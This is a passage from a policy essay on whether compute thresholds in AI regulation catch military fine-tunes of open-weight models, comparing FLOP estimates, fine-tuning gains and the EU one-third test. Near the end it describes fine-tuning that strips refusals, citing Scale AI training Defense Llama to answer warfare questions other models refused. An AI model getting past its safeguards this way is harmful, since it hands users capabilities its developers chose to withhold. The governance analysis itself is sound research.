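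A small laboratory would struggle to use the base models at the top of the table. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts K3's weights at about 1.4 terabytes, already in a compressed number format. Holding them in memory would take 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Llama 3.1 405B is more manageable because at four bits per weight it takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on one server.

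More models will cross both thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Both counts include closed models. If even a few of these models have open weights, military derivatives with cumulative totals above 10^26 will become common, even if militaries do no more training than they do now.

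### A filter for general-purpose models

Heim and Koessler would not be troubled by the gap between the added compute and the thresholds, because they want thresholds to serve only as a first filter. They compare this with filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Regulators use these numbers to decide where to look, not to measure harm.

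On this view, the threshold was never meant to catch fine-tunes that fall below it. Heim and Koessler expect evaluators to examine the base model and to fine-tune it during testing to see what it could do after modification. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives a related defence. It concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the most advanced models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

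The military cases show a weakness in the argument about base models, which works only if somebody had to examine the base. Every known base in the first table is below 10^25, so the threshold alone would not have required anyone to test LLaMA-13B, gpt-oss-20b or Llama 3 70B for potential military uses. Heim and Koessler can reply that models below the threshold don't pose risks of large-scale societal harm. This is convincing for Wuxin and TRACLM, because a model that gives advice on sprained ankles or summarises field manuals can do damage, but not of that kind.

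Unit 8200's model is a harder case. Its compute was probably a few hundred times below 10^25, yet Human Rights Watch worried that its guesses could incriminate people. Heim and Koessler would attribute such risks to how people use a model, and would address them through rules for applications, not models. That division is sensible in civilian life, but the EU Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so its rules on applications don't apply there either. Lowering the compute threshold would not fix this, because the exclusion would apply at any threshold.

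*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cautions regulators against using a compute figure, high or low, to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is a less direct measure of risk than capability. A ministry therefore can't treat a low figure for its fine-tune as evidence that the model is safe to field.

### Hooker's case against compute as a proxy

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." She argues that the link between compute and performance is loosening. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama 3 8B, and Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM, with 176 billion. She attributes much of the progress to cleaner data and better optimization. She also points out that neither the US nor the EU policy justified its threshold.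 Known harms, she notes, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised personal data, occur in models far below either threshold.

Newer evidence supports part of this. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash performs on par with V4-Pro while using at most 16 billion active parameters, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion. It attributes part of the gain to better selection of training data. These are internal tests, and the two models may have been trained on different amounts of text, so the saving in total compute could be smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

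Model size still seems to matter for knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a significant gap between the larger and smaller V4 models on knowledge questions and attributes it to the number of parameters, but the smaller model beat the best earlier open model at code and mathematics. Military question-answering depends heavily on knowledge, so an army probably gains more from a larger base model if it wants help with doctrine or intelligence than if it wants a coding assistant.

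In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy but say that she misdescribes how the laws use it, since the US order and the EU Act mainly use the threshold to trigger reporting and testing. On efficiency, they answer that methods improve gradually, so regulators can adjust the threshold. Hooker's examples are consistent with this, because Falcon and BLOOM are older than the small models that beat them. But Heim and Koessler are also conceding that a fixed threshold goes out of date.

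Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes the stronger claim that thresholds give developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. The military projects show no sign of this. Their developers used little compute because they had little suitable text or, in the Chinese cases, only one or two graphics cards. Most of these laws also don't apply to them.

In 2024 Hooker wrote that no deployed model met the US criterion and that the rules didn't specify how to count operations. The European Commission has since published detailed counting rules, and Epoch AI's projection implies that models above 10^26 operations now exist. But the status of an outside fine-tuner in California is unclear, which is the kind of underspecification she warned about.

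Her alternative is a threshold that moves with a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several performance measures. A percentile of compute alone would miss the military fine-tunes, which would rank near the bottom by added compute. A performance index might catch them, but it would need scores that can be compared across models, which Wuxin's word-matching scores and EdgeRunner's private questions don't provide. Someone other than the developer would also have to measure performance, and few militaries would hand over a classified model for that.

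### How much a small fine-tune can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) presents the most serious challenge to the reassuring reading of the table. The paper reviews methods that improve a model after its initial training and expresses each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". If fine-tuning raises a model's test score, the gain is the training compute that a model without the fine-tuning would need to reach the same score, divided by the training compute the original model used. A gain of 5 means that the method raised the score on that test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

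The team ran no experiments of its own. It usually searched published results for a larger model that lacked the improvement and performed worse than the improved model, so many of its estimates are lower bounds. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

| Method | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining | Compute-equivalent gain |
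|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, which learns to use a web browser | About 0.01% | Over 13 on a question-answering test |
| Toolformer, which learns to use a calculator, search and other tools | About 0.1% | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions |
| InstructGPT, which learns from human examples and preferences | About 0.3% | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests |
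| Orca, which imitates detailed answers from larger models | About 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
| Minerva, which trains on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 10% | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics |

Orca is the closest match to a military case because it has the same size and estimated pretraining compute as ChatBIT's base model. Microsoft fine-tuned it with four passes over 6 million examples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took 1.9×10^21 FLOP based on the text, or 2.2×10^21 based on the chips. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT in a broad range of subjects, although they estimate that ChatGPT took about 10 times as much compute to train, with a plausible range of 4 to 24. The fine-tuning produced this large improvement with about one-thirteenth of the compute at the one-third line.

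ChatBIT's developers used 60 times fewer examples than Orca's and, in the middle case, more than 80 times less compute. Orca also learned from the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so much of its gain depended on compute already spent training those models. ChatBIT's dialogues came from the internet, and nobody has shown that they produced the same kind of gain.

Heim and Koessler cite a range of 5 to 20 for gains from methods like those in the review. The table multiplies each base by 5 and by 20 to show what would happen if military fine-tuning were as effective.

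| Project | Base-model FLOP | Equivalent at a gain of 5 | Equivalent at a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | 7.8×10^22 | 3.9×10^23 | 1.6×10^24 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3×10^23 | 1.5×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| SALUTE | 1.7×10^24 | 8.5×10^24 | 3.4×10^25 |
| Defense Llama, if 70B | 6.3×10^24 | 3.2×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 |

Even with the larger gain, ChatBIT and EdgeRunner stay below 10^25. SALUTE could pass it, and Defense Llama could pass 10^26. No law counts compute this way, and the table's estimates are almost certainly too high. The gains apply to particular tests, while extra pretraining tends to improve performance generally. Davidson and colleagues warn that some of their own figures look implausibly high. Base models that can already follow instructions have also already gained much of the benefit.

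The military results point to smaller gains. EdgeRunner showed no detectable improvement on general military questions with eight times the compute. TRACLM version 3 outperformed another fine-tune of the same base model by as much on general knowledge as on Army questions.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous, to leave room for later improvements. Applied to compute, with a gain of 5 to 20, the same idea would start a closer look at 5×10^23 to 2×10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25. Llama 3 70B would then get a closer look, Qwen3-8B would be borderline and LLaMA-13B would still not qualify. This lower starting point would multiply the number of models that a regulator has to examine. Erben and colleagues advise the opposite, raising the threshold to 10^26.

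### Later measurements

Much of the later literature repeats the 2023 figures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises a review of 16 methods as finding about a fivefold gain for under 1% of pretraining compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still gives under 1% as typical for fine-tuning. Given what Cursor reports, that is no longer a safe general rule, but every military project with a known base model is far below 1%.

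*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after pretraining add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. Over three years that would compound to 27-fold, more than the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26. The estimate should carry little weight, since the same paper notes that nearly all the methods researchers have studied date from 2022 and 2023.

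A more direct experiment, *Scale or Reason?* (2025), trained some models on a larger model's ordinary answers and others on answers that included the reasoning. It reports that on one mathematics test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning beat a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers. When the reasoning data was mostly mathematical, the smaller models did noticeably worse on general subjects, and the loss was smaller but still present at 14 billion parameters. Ordinary answers from the same mathematical collection did not cause this loss.

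A military that wants a specialist model could therefore make a small one much better in one field, though somewhat worse in others. The military evidence on reasoning data is discouraging so far, because adding such data made EdgeRunner's results worse.

### The one-third test and small changes

The European Commission expects few modifications to meet its one-third test, and the military estimates are consistent with that. DLA Piper, an international law firm that advises companies, is less sure that the test measures the right thing. It says it has seen institutions fine-tune open-weight models with fairly small datasets and quickly change what the models could do, using far less than a third of the original compute. It therefore thinks a "significant change" to a model's generality or capability could occur well below that threshold. The firm names no institutions and gives no measurements,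 but Orca, at 2.5%, is a published example of the same effect.

Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still find a significant change below it. This is awkward for a contractor with a civilian business. The arithmetic is easy and gives a clear answer for every known base model in the table, but the wider test requires comparing the model before and after training, and most published military evaluations do not include that comparison.

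Fine-tuning is most likely to change a military model significantly by reducing its refusals. Scale AI, for example, trained Defense Llama to answer questions about warfare that other models had refused. Such training may add little knowledge, since the base model learned most of what it knows during pretraining. But it can change what users can obtain from the model, and therefore the risk, for a few hundred dollars of compute at the middle estimate. Heim and Koessler would want evaluators to discover this by fine-tuning the base model before its release. The threshold does not require anyone to do so for a base model below 10^25.

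CSIS also doubts that a 10^26 threshold fully captures the capabilities it is meant to regulate, but its main concern is that limits on publishing weights would leave the U.S. armed forces with fewer models to adapt. The largest base model in the first table, Llama 3 70B, used one-sixteenth of 10^26 operations in training, so a rule at that level would not have restricted any of these projects' base models. It could affect a military that wanted to build on Grok 3.
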